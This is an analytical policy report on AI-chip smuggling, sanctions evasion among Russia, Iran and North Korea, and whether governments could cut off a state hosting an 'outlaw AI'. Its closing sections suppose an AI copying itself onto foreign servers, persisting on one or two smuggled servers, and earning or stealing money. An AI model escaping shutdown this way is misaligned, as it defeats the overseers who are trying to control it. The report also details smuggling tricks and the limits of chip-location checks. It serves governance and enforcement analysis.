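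Bryanski reports in *Kazakhstan boosts AI cooperation with Russia* (Reuters) that sanctions have halted Russia's imports of the American chips needed to train AI models, and that Russia's AI supercomputers predate the war in Ukraine. The Indian shipments suggest that these imports had not fully stopped in 2024, though they may have nearly stopped by 2026.

### Waiting for Huawei

Russia's most obvious alternative is China. In May 2026 German Gref, the head of Sberbank, said he hoped to run the bank's GigaChat model on Chinese chips. The most advanced of these is Huawei's Ascend, which is still behind Nvidia's H200. Reuters reported that ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba were rushing to order Ascend chips, so Sberbank would have to compete for them with some of China's largest companies. Gref's talks in China were inconclusive, according to Bryanski's source.

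Huawei has been on an American trade blacklist since 2019, so it has less to lose by selling to Russia than SMIC had when it declined to make Russian processors. The shortage of Huawei's Ascend chips is probably the larger obstacle. Chinese companies want the same chips, and China's government has little reason to favour Sberbank over Alibaba. The shortage could ease within a few years if Chinese plants make many more Ascend chips.

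### Iran and North Korea

There seems to be no reliable count of AI accelerators in Iran or North Korea. Iran's Simorgh supercomputer dates from 2021 and is a poor guide to what the country has bought since. North Korean hackers and remote workers use AI tools, but they can do this through services hosted abroad.

A few hundred accelerators could enter either country without leaving any public trace. Tens of thousands would be harder to hide, because they would need tens of megawatts of electricity and a long series of large purchases.

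### Smuggling to China as an upper bound

Smuggling into China is the best available evidence of how many accelerators smugglers can deliver. The number smuggled there is a generous upper bound for Russia, Iran or North Korea, because Chinese buyers are far richer and China's domestic market is much larger. Reselling banned accelerators is also legal inside China, so sellers can advertise.

Researchers usually count AI chips in H100-equivalents, dividing a chip's peak speed on 8-bit arithmetic by that of an H100, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains. A newer B200 therefore counts as more than two H100s.

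| Estimate | Period | Middle estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | About 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| ChinaTalk | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The first range comes from *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National* (2025), by CNAS, a Washington think tank. The estimators think each of the other two ranges has a 90 per cent chance of containing the true figure. Epoch's middle estimate equals about a third of China's total AI computing power and about 3 per cent of the world's.

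Epoch reached its figure in two ways. The first starts from indictments and press investigations, which together describe about 282,000 H100-equivalents that someone allegedly diverted or that went missing. In simplified form:

total smuggled = alleged chips × share that really reached China ÷ share of smuggling that investigators detect

If half of the alleged chips reached China and investigators detect 25 per cent of all smuggling, the total is 564,000. It falls to 176,000 if they detect 80 per cent and rises to 1.4 million if they detect 10 per cent. The half is only an illustration, but 10 and 80 per cent are the ends of Epoch's range for detection. The detection rate accounts for most of the uncertainty. Epoch based its middle value of 25 per cent partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which are a weak basis for judging chip smuggling.

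The second method multiplies the number of sellers in China's grey market by what each might sell in a year. In 2024 The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 sellers and The New York Times nearly 100. This gives a somewhat higher total of about 700,000, with an even wider range.

The three organisations' estimates are less independent than they look. ChinaTalk built its figure on CNAS's, and Epoch's second method also follows CNAS. About nine-tenths of the computing power on Epoch's list of diversions comes from two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 may have gone to China, but some could have been somewhere Nvidia did not look.

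Even so, the true total is very likely in the hundreds of thousands. The servers Russia got from India would be little more than 1 per cent of Epoch's middle estimate.

### The Supermicro case

In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three men over servers that Supermicro is widely believed to have made. A company in Southeast Asia had bought about $2.5 billion worth of the servers in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use. The prosecutors say brokers had many of them repackaged in unmarked boxes and sent to China, including at least $510 million worth between late April and mid-May 2025.

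Epoch estimates that the $2.5 billion corresponds to about 80,000 accelerators. By the same ratio, $510 million would be around 16,000 accelerators in about three weeks, nearly twice as many as Russia got from India.

When the US Commerce Department came to inspect the servers, the broker Ting-Wei Sun and another man allegedly filled a warehouse with thousands of dummy servers. Surveillance cameras recorded them using a hair dryer to move labels and serial numbers onto the dummies, according to The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case*. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* dates the staging to December 2025, at least seven months after some of the real machines had left.

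Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026, and his sentencing is planned for September 2027. Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Supermicro, has pleaded not guilty, and the third man is a fugitive. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* says that Liaw's trial was due to begin on 2 November. In mid-November the allegations had not been proven in court, according to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer*. Prosecutors did not charge Supermicro, which denies knowing about the scheme.

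### Other cases and their outcomes

According to the prosecutor, the first conviction for diverting AI chips came in Texas in late 2025. Alan Hsu admitted that he and his company, Hao Global, had smuggled Nvidia chips. The company had done no business for ten years until October 2024, when it began ordering H100s and H200s from a supplier in North Carolina. KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) reports that more than $50 million arrived in wire transfers linked to China.

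Hsu bought or tried to buy $160 million worth of chips, and about $50 million of them reached China. For his first sale, he sent the chips to Singapore with papers describing them as "Computer Servers", and they went on to Hong Kong, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*. In a separate scheme, an undercover agent in New Jersey watched workers replace Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, Sandkyan. Agents seized more than $30 million of equipment the next day.

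Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, so its prosecutors have used fraud law instead. They say managers of Aperia, a local company, told Dell, Supermicro and Asus that an Aperia firm would be the final user of servers that actually went to Malaysia. Infobae's *Singapur acusa a un quinto implicado en el caso de los servidores* (2026) reports that the police had charged five people and six companies by November 2026. The latest defendants are due back in court in January 2027.

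The newest charges concern 917 servers worth a little over $100 million. Fakti.bg's *Fifth Defendant in Nvidia Chip Case in Singapore* notes that the authorities do not claim all of them contained Nvidia chips. The average price of about $110,000 per server is also a reason to doubt that they all did, since eight H100s alone would cost around $200,000.

Taiwan has indicted nine people over smuggled B300s, which are newer Nvidia accelerators, and American agents have arrested the head of a California company over $300 million of AI servers. These cases show that investigators can trace large purchases. But in the Supermicro, Texas and Singapore cases, the buyers had been operating for months or years before anyone charged them, and many of the chips were gone.

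### What smuggled servers cost

A server with eight B300s reportedly costs about $1 million on China's grey market, compared with about $550,000 through normal channels. This premium of roughly 80 per cent is within Epoch's general range of 50 to 100 per cent for smuggled accelerators.

The Chinese price also affects other sanctioned buyers. A trader who can get $1 million for a server in Shenzhen has no reason to accept less from a Russian buyer, who may also be harder to reach and riskier to deal with. Chinese demand may be another reason Russia's imports fell in 2026, though nobody seems to have measured this.

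At $1 million per server, the $2.1 billion that North Korea's hackers might keep from the Binance theft would buy about 17,000 B300 chips. A cluster of 100,000 chips would cost $12.5 billion, almost as much as would be invested in Russian chipmaking over a decade under Sberbank's draft strategy. Even at the normal price, the cluster would cost nearly $7 billion, many times what Russian customers spent on AI servers in 2025. Russia might therefore not have built a cluster of that size even without sanctions, so its absence cannot be attributed to export controls alone.

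### Why accelerators are easier to control than ordinary chips

Unlike ordinary chips, advanced accelerators come from only a few companies, and Nvidia makes most of them. A B300 normally costs almost $70,000, so a seller can afford to check who the buyer is, and a large order from an unknown company looks odd. Nvidia also inspects some customers' sites, which is how the gap in Megaspeed's stock was discovered.

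Buyers who want to train a large model also need thousands of accelerators in one place, joined by very fast network connections. A hundred small smuggled lots with different owners do not form such a cluster. Factories can use ordinary chips as they arrive, however, because each missile or drone needs only a few.

Electricity use reveals only the largest clusters. The accelerators from India would draw about 6 megawatts, excluding cooling, if they were all H100s. The Russian online retailer Wildberries plans data centres totalling 20 megawatts by 2027, so a 6-megawatt cluster could easily pass for part of a retailer's data centres. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would draw at least 70 megawatts and be much harder to disguise.

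Smuggled accelerators also come without the maker's warranty. Workshops in Shenzhen have repaired banned Nvidia chips since at least 2025, but that trade depends on China's large smuggled stock. A country with a few thousand accelerators would probably have to strip some for parts, as Russian airlines do with aircraft.

None of this stopped the smugglers in the cases above. High prices make sellers more careful, but also make each sale worth hiding. Epoch describes a $120 million Chinese order that was large enough to trigger an on-site inspection by Nvidia, yet it still counts the chips as smuggled.

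There are also few government inspectors. CNAS found in 2025 that the Commerce Department's export control bureau had less money for enforcement than before, adjusted for inflation, even though it had gained many new duties since 2022.

Russia has had enough accelerators to run its own AI services and train models like GigaChat. It has nowhere near enough to compete with the largest American clusters, partly because of export controls and partly because it lacks the money.

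### Renting accelerators abroad

A sanctioned buyer can also use accelerators over the internet without importing them. American rules generally let Chinese customers rent them in third countries, as long as the provider screens out sanctioned parties and banned uses. Megaspeed, for example, legally rented computing power in Malaysia to Alibaba, according to Wall Street Journal reporting relayed in PTI's *Chinese National Charged In Singapore Played Key Role In Megaspeed* (2026). The newspaper says some of the servers later went to a Shanghai company, in breach of the export controls. Megaspeed says its business is lawful.

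ChinaTalk points out that the United States has no general requirement for cloud providers to check who their customers are. Sberbank, which is under American sanctions, could not easily rent from them under its own name, but it might be able to through a front company.

Russian companies may move some of their computing to Kazakhstan. A new Russian decree lets companies use data centres abroad if the security services agree, and President Tokayev told Vladimir Putin in November 2026 that Sberbank and Yandex were welcome in the Kazakh market. Neither company has said publicly whether it will move any computing there.

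Kazakhstan does not have many AI accelerators to rent out yet. Its telecoms company, Kazakhtelecom, had installed 880 recent Nvidia accelerators by October, according to ServerNews' *Казахстан расширит мощности ИИ ЦОД на чипах NVIDIA*. Freedom Holding, a Kazakh financial group, is ordering up to 300 B300 servers, which would hold about 2,400 accelerators. Cyprus Mail's *NVIDIA chief backs Kazakhstan’s ambition to export AI computing* (2026) reports that the group plans to open them to businesses and developers as a public cloud in 2027.

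The US government has licensed Firebird, an American company, to send 45,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell accelerators to Kazakhstan, about five times the number in the Indian shipments. Pravda.Ru's *Russian Firms Seek Data Center Capacity in Kazakhstan Amid Domestic Saturation* says that a planned site in the same area is unlikely to take Russian clients, because it is meant for an American tenant and uses American chips. The article is thinly sourced, but the reasoning is sound, since a provider that served sanctioned customers could lose its licence and future chip supply. For now, the Russian firms it describes mostly want backup storage, which needs no accelerators.

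Renting accelerators gives a sanctioned state less control than smuggling them. The provider can cut off a customer in minutes, and the provider's government can order it to do so. A state hosting an outlaw AI could hardly rely on rented accelerators once their owner knew what was running on them.

### Licences and location checks

The United States has repeatedly changed its policy on selling accelerators to China. In April 2025 it began requiring licences for the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier rules, and it lifted the restriction that July. In December President Trump said Nvidia could sell China the more powerful H200, with a 25 per cent fee, according to PC Gamer's *The US gov shut down a $160 million smuggling operation*. The Commerce Department agreed in January 2026 to consider licences for chips of that class case by case.

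China was reportedly planning its own limits on H200 imports, so it is unclear how far legal sales will replace smuggling. The change did not allow sales of the newer B200 and B300, which smugglers had already turned to, or loosen the rules for Russia, Iran or North Korea.

Some American lawmakers want accelerators to report their location. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, proposed requiring this of exported advanced chips. Nvidia has developed optional software that could do something similar.

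One way to check a location is to time a reply. A trusted computer at a known place sends the accelerator a question that only that particular chip can answer, using a secret key stored inside it. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so:

greatest possible distance = reply time × 200 km per millisecond ÷ 2

A chip that responds to a computer in Singapore within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,000 kilometres away. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, so a response from there would take at least 38 milliseconds. The dummy servers in the Supermicro case would have failed this test, because an empty casing with a genuine serial number has no key to respond with.

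The check has limits. A slow reply may mean only that the network is busy, and someone who extracts the key could answer from elsewhere. Accelerators already sold may not support the check. A smuggler can also keep the chip off the internet, and investigators would then know from the missing reply that something was wrong, but not where the chip had gone. They would learn this within days, early enough to stop the next shipment to the same buyer.

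## Supply among Russia, Iran and North Korea

Although Russia, Iran and North Korea all lack advanced chips, each has had something another needed. North Korea had artillery shells and labour to spare, Iran had a cheap long-range drone, and Russia had oil, food and better air defences. They have traded these since 2022, and with its partners' help Russia has sustained attacks on Ukraine that it would have struggled to keep up alone.

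### What the three have exchanged

In this table, a transfer counts as confirmed if the sender or receiver has admitted it, or if outsiders have photographed or examined the goods. The evidence for the other transfers comes from officials' statements or leaked documents.

| From and to | What | When | Who reports it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea to Russia | 4.2 to 9 million shells and rockets | From August 2023 | MSMT, Open Source Centre | Confirmed, but the number is uncertain |
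| North Korea to Russia | At least 100 ballistic missiles | 2024 | A government in the MSMT | Use confirmed from wreckage; number alleged |
| North Korea to Russia | Over 14,000 troops | October 2024 to March 2025 | Governments in the MSMT | Deployment confirmed by both sides |
| North Korea to Russia | 15,000 to 30,000 workers | End of 2025 | MSMT | Number estimated; Pyongyang calls its labour abroad legitimate |
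| Iran to Russia | Shahed drones, then their design | From 2022 | Ukraine, Western governments, leaked documents | Drones confirmed; Iran admits only a few |
| Iran to Russia | Short-range ballistic missiles | 2024 | United States | Alleged; Iran denies it |
| Russia to North Korea | Over a million barrels of fuel | March to October 2024 | Open Source Centre, BBC | Tanker visits confirmed; quantity estimated |
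| Russia to North Korea | Food | From 2023 | South Korea | Alleged in quantity |
| Russia to North Korea | Air defence, jamming equipment, missile data | From late 2024 | Governments in the MSMT | Alleged |
| Russia to Iran | Satellite images and other intelligence | 2026 | American, European and Ukrainian officials | Alleged; Russia denies it |
| Russia to Iran | Drone parts, help with missile engines | 2023 to 2026 | Western officials, leaked documents | Alleged; Russia admits sending some military equipment |

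Estimates of how many shells North Korea has sent Russia differ widely. One government told the MSMT that Russian ships carried as many as 9 million rounds in 49 shipments in 2024. The Open Source Centre estimated 4.2 to 5.8 million from August 2023 to March 2025, but it counted only 122mm and 152mm munitions, while the 9 million figure covers a wider mix. Even its low estimate comes to about 2.5 million a year, not far below the 3 million shells a year that NATO officials thought Russia was making in early 2024.

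North Korea was making new weapons for the war as well as emptying old stores. Conflict Armament Research found the number 113 stamped on part of a missile it examined in August 2024. If this refers to the year 113 in North Korea's calendar, which is 2024, the missile was at most eight months old. The MSMT lists six Russian cargo aircraft that carried missiles or related cargo from North Korea in November and December 2023, shortly before the strike on Kharkiv on 2 January 2024. North Korea also sent long-range guns and rocket launchers, more than 200 vehicles in total.

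North Korean soldiers began leaving for Russia in October 2024, wearing Russian uniforms. Russian forces trained them in artillery, drones and trench clearing, and by December some were fighting in Russia's Kursk region. The two governments acknowledged the deployment only in April 2025. North Korea justified it under the treaty the two countries had signed in June 2024, which obliges each to help the other if attacked.

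In return, according to governments in the MSMT, Russia supplied at least one Pantsir air-defence vehicle, along with jamming equipment and instruction in how to use it. Russia also shared data on how North Korean missiles had performed in Ukraine, which helped improve their guidance. North Korea could hardly have got this data from its own tests, and customs checks could not have stopped the transfer. Two sanctioned North Korean banks received ruble accounts from Russia at a bank in South Ossetia, a breakaway region of Georgia. South Korea's defence minister said in February 2024 that food made up the largest share of Russia's shipments.

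The trade continued in 2026. On 30 July Russia fired North Korean ballistic missiles at Ukraine for the first time in a long while, according to the Ukrainian outlet Zaxid.net. Ukrainian intelligence then said that Russia planned to host a North Korean missile unit with six launchers and 120 missiles, and President Zelensky said that up to 50,000 North Korean troops might come. Neither claim is confirmed. On 7 September Russia and North Korea opened the first road bridge between them. Goods that cross it pass through no third country, so Washington has no middleman to threaten with secondary sanctions.

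### From the Shahed to the Geran

In September 2022, Russia began attacking Ukraine with Iran's Shahed-136, a drone that flies into its target and explodes. Iran first denied supplying the drones, but in November said it had sent a small number before the invasion. Russia calls its own version the Geran.

Leaked documents that The Washington Post described in 2023 set out a plan to build 6,000 Iranian-designed drones by the summer of 2025 at Alabuga, an industrial zone in Tatarstan. Workers would first assemble kits from Iran, then make the airframes and fit Iranian engines and electronics, and finally build most of the drone with little Iranian help. The documents listed 130 electronic components, only four made in Russia. More than 90 per cent of the drone's chips and electrical parts came from Western companies, mostly American. Iran could therefore give Russia the design and teach it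 to build the drone, but Russia had to get the chips through the same kind of middlemen that Iran used.

It evidently found enough of them. Ukrainian intelligence counted 2,738 drones from Alabuga in 2023 and 5,760 in the first nine months of 2024, so monthly output rose from about 230 to 640. For 2026 the estimates vary:

- Báo Mới's *Nga có thể tăng gần 80% sản lượng UAV tự sát Geran* gives a Ukrainian estimate of more than 36,000 a year, or about 3,000 a month.
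- El Español's *Rusia fabrica 3.000 drones Geran-4 y Geran-5 al mes* (2026) reports the same monthly figure from Ukrainian military intelligence, but only for the two newest jet-powered models.
- A report for CSIS, a Washington think tank, puts the plant's capacity at over 5,500 a month, according to The Insider's *Up to 12,000 North Koreans work under conditions of forced labor* (2026).

If Russia makes 3,000 jet-powered drones a month and still makes the older propeller model, it makes more than 36,000 drones a year in total. Even 3,000 a month would be about thirteen times the 2023 rate. Ukrainian intelligence says the target is 11,000 a month, according to Sözcü's *Dev silah fabrikasını genişletip seri üretime geçecekler*. All these numbers come from Ukraine, which is at war with Russia, or from analysts who rely partly on Ukrainian information, but the wreckage of thousands of drones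 in Ukraine leaves little doubt that production is rising.

Russia now makes the airframes itself. In 2025 Alabuga's director told Russian television that the plant also made engines from aluminium bars and assembled its own electronics from chips. But its earlier jet model used a Chinese engine, the Telefly JT80. El Español reports that the Geran-4's engine has about twice the thrust. The Insider found that an anti-jamming antenna on the Geran-4 resembles one designed by the Chinese company Harxon.

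Russia is also trying to replace imported carbon fibre, the light, strong material in the airframes. Báo Mới reports that a factory at Alabuga plans to add 500 tonnes a year by 2029. David Albright, a weapons analyst, estimates that this would be enough for about 28,000 airframes, at 18 kilograms each. The factory makes the fibre by heating a plastic called PAN. According to the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN, the Institute for the Study of War says China sent Russia 46 tonnes of PAN material early in 2026. Making a tonne of carbon fibre takes about two tonnes of PAN, so 46 tonnes would be enough for only about 1,300 airframes. That is less than two weeks' output at 3,000 a month, so Russia must have received more or had another source.

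Russia seems to regard Ukrainian attacks as a serious threat to the plant. It is building 42,000 square metres of underground space there, and Sözcü describes two rows of towers around the main workshops with metal nets between them to stop drones.

### North Koreans in the drone plants

Alabuga also needs workers. According to the CSIS report, its recruiters promise service jobs to young women from Africa, Latin America and Asia, then take their passports and put about 90 per cent of them to work on drones. Students at the zone's college start at 15. Since 2025 North Korea has supplied a larger group of workers.

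It is unclear how many North Koreans work in Russia's drone industry. The Insider's *Russia employs thousands of North Koreans to build combat drones* (2026) gives the MSMT's estimate of up to 25,000 across the industry, but the Bulgarian site Actualno quotes the MSMT as placing up to 25,000 at Alabuga itself. Ukrainian intelligence, which the CSIS report cites, says up to 12,000 have gone to Alabuga.

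The higher figure, 25,000, is hard to reconcile with the MSMT's other findings. The team's upper estimate for all of Russia is 30,000 workers, and it says they are mainly in construction, farming and other sectors. If 25,000 were making drones, at most 5,000 would be left for everything else. A number closer to the Ukrainian figure seems more likely for Alabuga, though that figure is also a maximum.

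The Russian state's part in the scheme is easier to establish. In 2025 Russia issued more than 36,400 visas to North Koreans, nearly 35,800 of them for students, according to VB.kg's *До 25 тысяч граждан КНДР могут быть задействованы на российских заводах*. Some of the visas may have gone to genuine students or to people who received more than one. The Kyiv Independent's *Russia using North Korean laborers on student visas to illicitly build drones* reports that Russia also changed its law to let people on student visas earn money. The MSMT also alleges bribes to Russian universities.

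The reported pay fits full-time factory work better than study. At the CSIS report's rate of $2.50 an hour, a worker would need 3,000 hours to earn $7,500 a year, the average the MSMT reports. That is about 58 hours a week with no holidays.

### What Iran got in its own war

When the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, neither Russia nor North Korea joined the fighting. Russia's treaty with Iran, signed in January 2025, contains no promise of mutual defence, unlike Russia's treaty with North Korea.

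Russia seems to have helped Iran with intelligence and drones. The Wall Street Journal reported in March that Moscow had told Iran where American forces were and supplied satellite images, according to Ynetnews' *Russia gave Iran satellite imagery, drone technology*. Moscow had also reportedly sent parts that made Shahed drones more accurate, and advised Iran on how many to launch and at what height they should attack. Iran had given Russia the drone four years earlier and was now getting improvements based on Russia's experience in Ukraine.

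Russian satellites made at least 24 surveys across 11 countries, and Moscow shared the images with Tehran, according to a Ukrainian assessment reported in Ynetnews' *Russian satellites helped Iran target US and regional sites* (2026). By August, NBC News had reported that Russia also supplied signals intelligence, gathered from intercepted radio and electronic emissions (The Yeshiva World's *RUSSIA AIDS IRAN*).

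On 26 March, Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, denied that Russia had shared intelligence with Iran but acknowledged that it had delivered some types of military equipment, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Missiles : la Russie soupçonnée d'aider l'Iran à développer des armes* (2026). He may have meant deliveries before the war. Ukraine has a reason to link Russia to attacks on Americans, but American and European officials have made similar claims, and President Trump said in March that Putin might be helping Iran "a bit". Some intelligence sharing is therefore likely.

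Help with missiles could matter more in the long run. On 2 December The Wall Street Journal reported that Russian engineers were helping Iran copy the RD-250, a Soviet engine that once powered intercontinental missiles. Iran obtained information about the engine from North Korea in 2011 but first tested its own version in March 2025, according to Infokava's *Russia helping Iran build engine for intercontinental missiles, WSJ reports*. If the account is right, Iran needed North Korea for the design and Russia for the skill to build it.

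There were earlier signs of such work. According to Tempo's *Sejumlah Pakar Rudal Rusia Kunjungi Iran di Tengah Konflik Melawan Israel*, Reuters found that seven Russians with senior military backgrounds, several of them missile or artillery specialists, had bookings to fly to Tehran in April and September 2024. Reuters could not establish what they did there, and most of those it phoned denied having been to Iran or working for the military. Defence24's *They want to strike the US with intercontinental missiles. Russia is helping* reports that the Financial Times later described a secret programme, under way since 2023, in which a Russian missile maker helped Iran with ramjet engines for cruise missiles.

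Russia has withheld much from Iran. Western officials see no evidence that it is helping Iran with guidance for an intercontinental missile or with protecting the warhead as it re-enters the atmosphere. They think Iran still needs several years to build a usable intercontinental missile. An American official told The Wall Street Journal that Russian help was not enabling Iran to rebuild the arsenal it had lost in the war. In November the Financial Times reported on documents in which Russia agreed to supply 90 launchers for helicopter missiles, but nobody has confirmed that they arrived.

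North Korea did even less to help Iran, at least at first. South Korea's intelligence service said in April that Pyongyang had sent Iran no weapons or supplies since the war began, according to The Straits Times' *North Korea distancing itself from Iran to leave door open*. Pyongyang had also offered no public condolences after air strikes killed Iran's supreme leader. The service thought Kim Jong Un wanted to keep talks with Trump possible. In November an Emirati news site claimed that North Koreans were working remotely with Iranian technicians to restore underground missile bases, but Washington has not confirmed this, the Israeli site Walla reports.

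North Korea gave Russia far more than either country gave Iran. Russia could offer Pyongyang fuel, food and military technology in return. Iran, under blockade, had much less to offer, and helping it openly risked a quarrel with the United States.

### What the three cannot give each other

Trade among the three works best for goods that one of them already has or can make with few imports. It does little to relieve shortages that all three share. None of them can sell another a new Western airliner or a modern AI accelerator, except from its own small smuggled stock.

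However, they can help each other smuggle. Russia's A7 payment network allegedly served Iran's central bank, and a front company in one country can buy for a customer in another. A partner like Russia could send a state hosting an outlaw AI fuel, air defences and the names of willing traders, but the accelerators would still have to come from outside the group.

### China's part

Russia, Iran and North Korea get much of what they cannot make through China, which is also the largest buyer of Iran's oil and accounts for almost all of North Korea's recorded trade. China's trade with Russia was about $245 billion in 2024, roughly fifty times Russia's trade with Iran. These figures leave out most arms transfers, but the gap is too large for those to close.

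Beijing says it does not supply weapons to either side in the Ukraine war, strictly controls dual-use exports and carries out UN resolutions on North Korea. It says sanctions are illegal unless the Security Council has authorised them, and it describes its business with Russia and Iran as normal trade.

China has set some limits. It began requiring licences for certain drones and drone parts in September 2023. Some North Korean workers also began going home in 2023, though others have since arrived. The Chinese banks and chipmakers that turned Russian customers away seem to have acted out of fear of Washington rather than on Beijing's orders.

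The evidence that Beijing tolerates the trade is stronger. In July 2025 Reuters reported that Chinese drone engines were reaching a Russian arms maker in shipments labelled as industrial refrigeration units. China's foreign ministry said it did not know of such exports. False labels can deceive customs officers, so the ministry may not have known about one shipment, but that is a poor excuse for the whole trade. Governments in the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) had also given China the names of people laundering North Korea's stolen cryptocurrency, apparently to little effect.

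There is much less evidence that Beijing directs the trade. The clearest case is its order in May 2026 that Chinese firms ignore American sanctions on five refineries. The order protected purchases that the refineries already wanted to make. China's foreign minister reportedly told the EU in July 2025 that Beijing could not accept a Russian defeat. That suggests a motive for keeping Russia supplied, but a centrally run aid programme is unlikely, because Chinese exporters charge Russia several times the normal price for machine tools and Sberbank has to compete with Alibaba for Huawei's chips.

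China therefore seems mostly to let its companies profit from trade with all three countries, and to restrain them when that trade threatens something it values more. It could probably hurt Russia's drone production more by strictly enforcing its own export rules than Iran could by ending all cooperation with Russia.

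## Whether the evidence carries over to a state hosting an outlaw AI

An outlaw AI host is a state that knowingly lets an AI system run on its territory after other governments have demanded that it shut the system down. A state that doesn't know about the AI is not a host. If an AI had copied itself onto rented servers in Malaysia, for example, the Malaysian government would probably switch them off once someone told it, so there would be no reason to impose sanctions. If it refused, it would become a host, though it could hide its refusal by claiming to have found nothing, as China did when the UN panel asked about the Hong Kong companies that paid for North Korea's fuel.

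A state hosting an outlaw AI also differs from one building a banned AI. A builder needs skilled researchers and thousands of accelerators for months or years, and other governments can try to stop it before the AI exists. A host may receive a finished AI and need only enough hardware to run it. Most writing on how governments might enforce a ban on dangerous AI concerns builders, so some of it applies poorly to hosts.

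### The argument from sanctions evasion

The case for thinking that other governments could not cut off a host has four premises:

1. States under heavy sanctions still obtain controlled goods.
2. They obtain them through states and firms that decline to enforce the sanctions.
3. An outlaw AI host would find such partners too.
4. What got through would meet the AI's needs.

The first premise holds for most of the goods that matter here. Smugglers have moved Nvidia chips to both China and Russia, as Gerut (2026) reports in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*. But Russia has not been able to buy new Western airliners, and its imports of complete AI servers seem to have fallen to tens of units in 2026. The premise is safer if it is limited to "many controlled goods".

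The second premise is right about the largest channels, such as Hong Kong and the Emirates, but it leaves out deception. Many banks that serve Russia's A7 network apparently don't know it, and the hackers who robbed Bybit needed no foreign government's permission. Some evasion would therefore continue even if every government tried to enforce the sanctions. This helps the argument, because a host that needed only a little evasion might manage it without any willing partner.

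The third premise is the weakest. Russia, Iran and North Korea get help from traders who want money and from governments that want other things in return, such as artillery shells. A host could offer a government the AI's work, including software, research and hacking, without shipping anything. But a government afraid of the AI would want it switched off, whatever the host offered.

Nobody knows how many governments would be that afraid. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed optimistic answer in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that thinks superintelligence (AI far better than people at all mental tasks) would probably cause human extinction. They draft a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide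 halt. They expect nearly all other states to join, some out of fear of the technology, some for access to chips and some under threat of sanctions. They concede that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to such a halt.

Russia voted for sanctions on North Korea in 2017 but broke them once it needed North Korean shells. A government that feared an outlaw AI when it signed a treaty might also change its mind once the state hosting it had something that government badly wanted.

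### How much hardware the AI would need

Whether the fourth premise holds depends on what the AI is doing. Running a trained model takes far less computing power than training it. One or two servers with eight accelerators each can run many of today's large models.

A rough formula gives the training time:

time = total operations ÷ (number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of peak speed achieved)

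Scher and colleagues put the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that was close to the best of early 2025, at about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. An H100 can do at most 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. If 10,000 of them ran at 40 per cent of that speed, which is an assumption, then:

4 × 10²⁴ ÷ (10,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4) ≈ 1 million seconds, or about 12 days

The real project would take much longer because engineers run many experiments before the final training run. The host would also need the data and the engineers. Still, 10,000 accelerators is only slightly more than the roughly 8,900 that one Indian company may have sent to Russia in five months of 2024.

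| What the AI would do | Rough hardware needed | Could smugglers supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Keep one copy running | One or two servers | Almost certainly |
| Run many copies that work for money | Hundreds to thousands of accelerators | Probably, over months |
| Train a model like DeepSeek-R1 | About 10,000 H100s | Possibly; Russia may have received nearly that many in 2024 |
| Keep up with the largest American clusters | 200,000 or more | Very unlikely outside China |

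The fourth premise is therefore true for an AI that only has to survive and probably false for one that has to keep up with the leading companies.

### What $2 billion would buy

Suppose the host has $2 billion, roughly as much as North Korea's hackers stole in 2025. A server with eight of Nvidia's B300 accelerators costs about $550,000 in the United States, so $2 billion would buy about 3,600 servers, or 29,000 accelerators.

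A host could hardly buy at that price. The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China* reports that the Chinese price nearly doubled within months, and attributes the rise to scarcity as American curbs tightened. A later Financial Times survey of Chinese traders, relayed in OODA Loop's *Nvidia's banned AI chips double in price on China's black market*, found an even higher price in China and a lower one in the United States.

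| Price of an eight-chip server | Market and source | Accelerators for $2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $400,000 | United States, OODA Loop | 40,000 |
| $550,000 | United States, The Standard | 29,000 |
| $1 million | China, The Standard | 16,000 |
| $1.1 million | China, OODA Loop | 14,500 |

Even at the highest of these prices, the host could afford more than 10,000 accelerators, and a B300 is at least twice as fast as an H100. Finding someone to sell it nearly 2,000 servers could therefore be harder than paying for them. Russia is far richer than North Korea, and its companies were willing to pay rising prices for AI servers, yet few complete servers reached them in 2026. A single $2 billion order would also push prices up further and attract investigators.

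### What might make isolation easier

Most of the evidence from Russia, Iran and North Korea comes from cases in which China tolerates the trade. An outlaw AI might threaten China as much as it threatens the United States, and China could close more channels at once than any other country. If Beijing enforced the ban, a host would lose Hong Kong's trading companies, the brokers who turn stolen tokens into yuan and any chance of buying Huawei's accelerators.

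But China might not see the threat in time. Delaney observes in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* that influential people in China seem more likely than those in the United States to doubt that today's type of AI will lead to superintelligence. The hosted AI also might not be a superintelligence. If it mainly robbed Western banks and companies, Beijing could treat it much as it treats North Korea's hackers.

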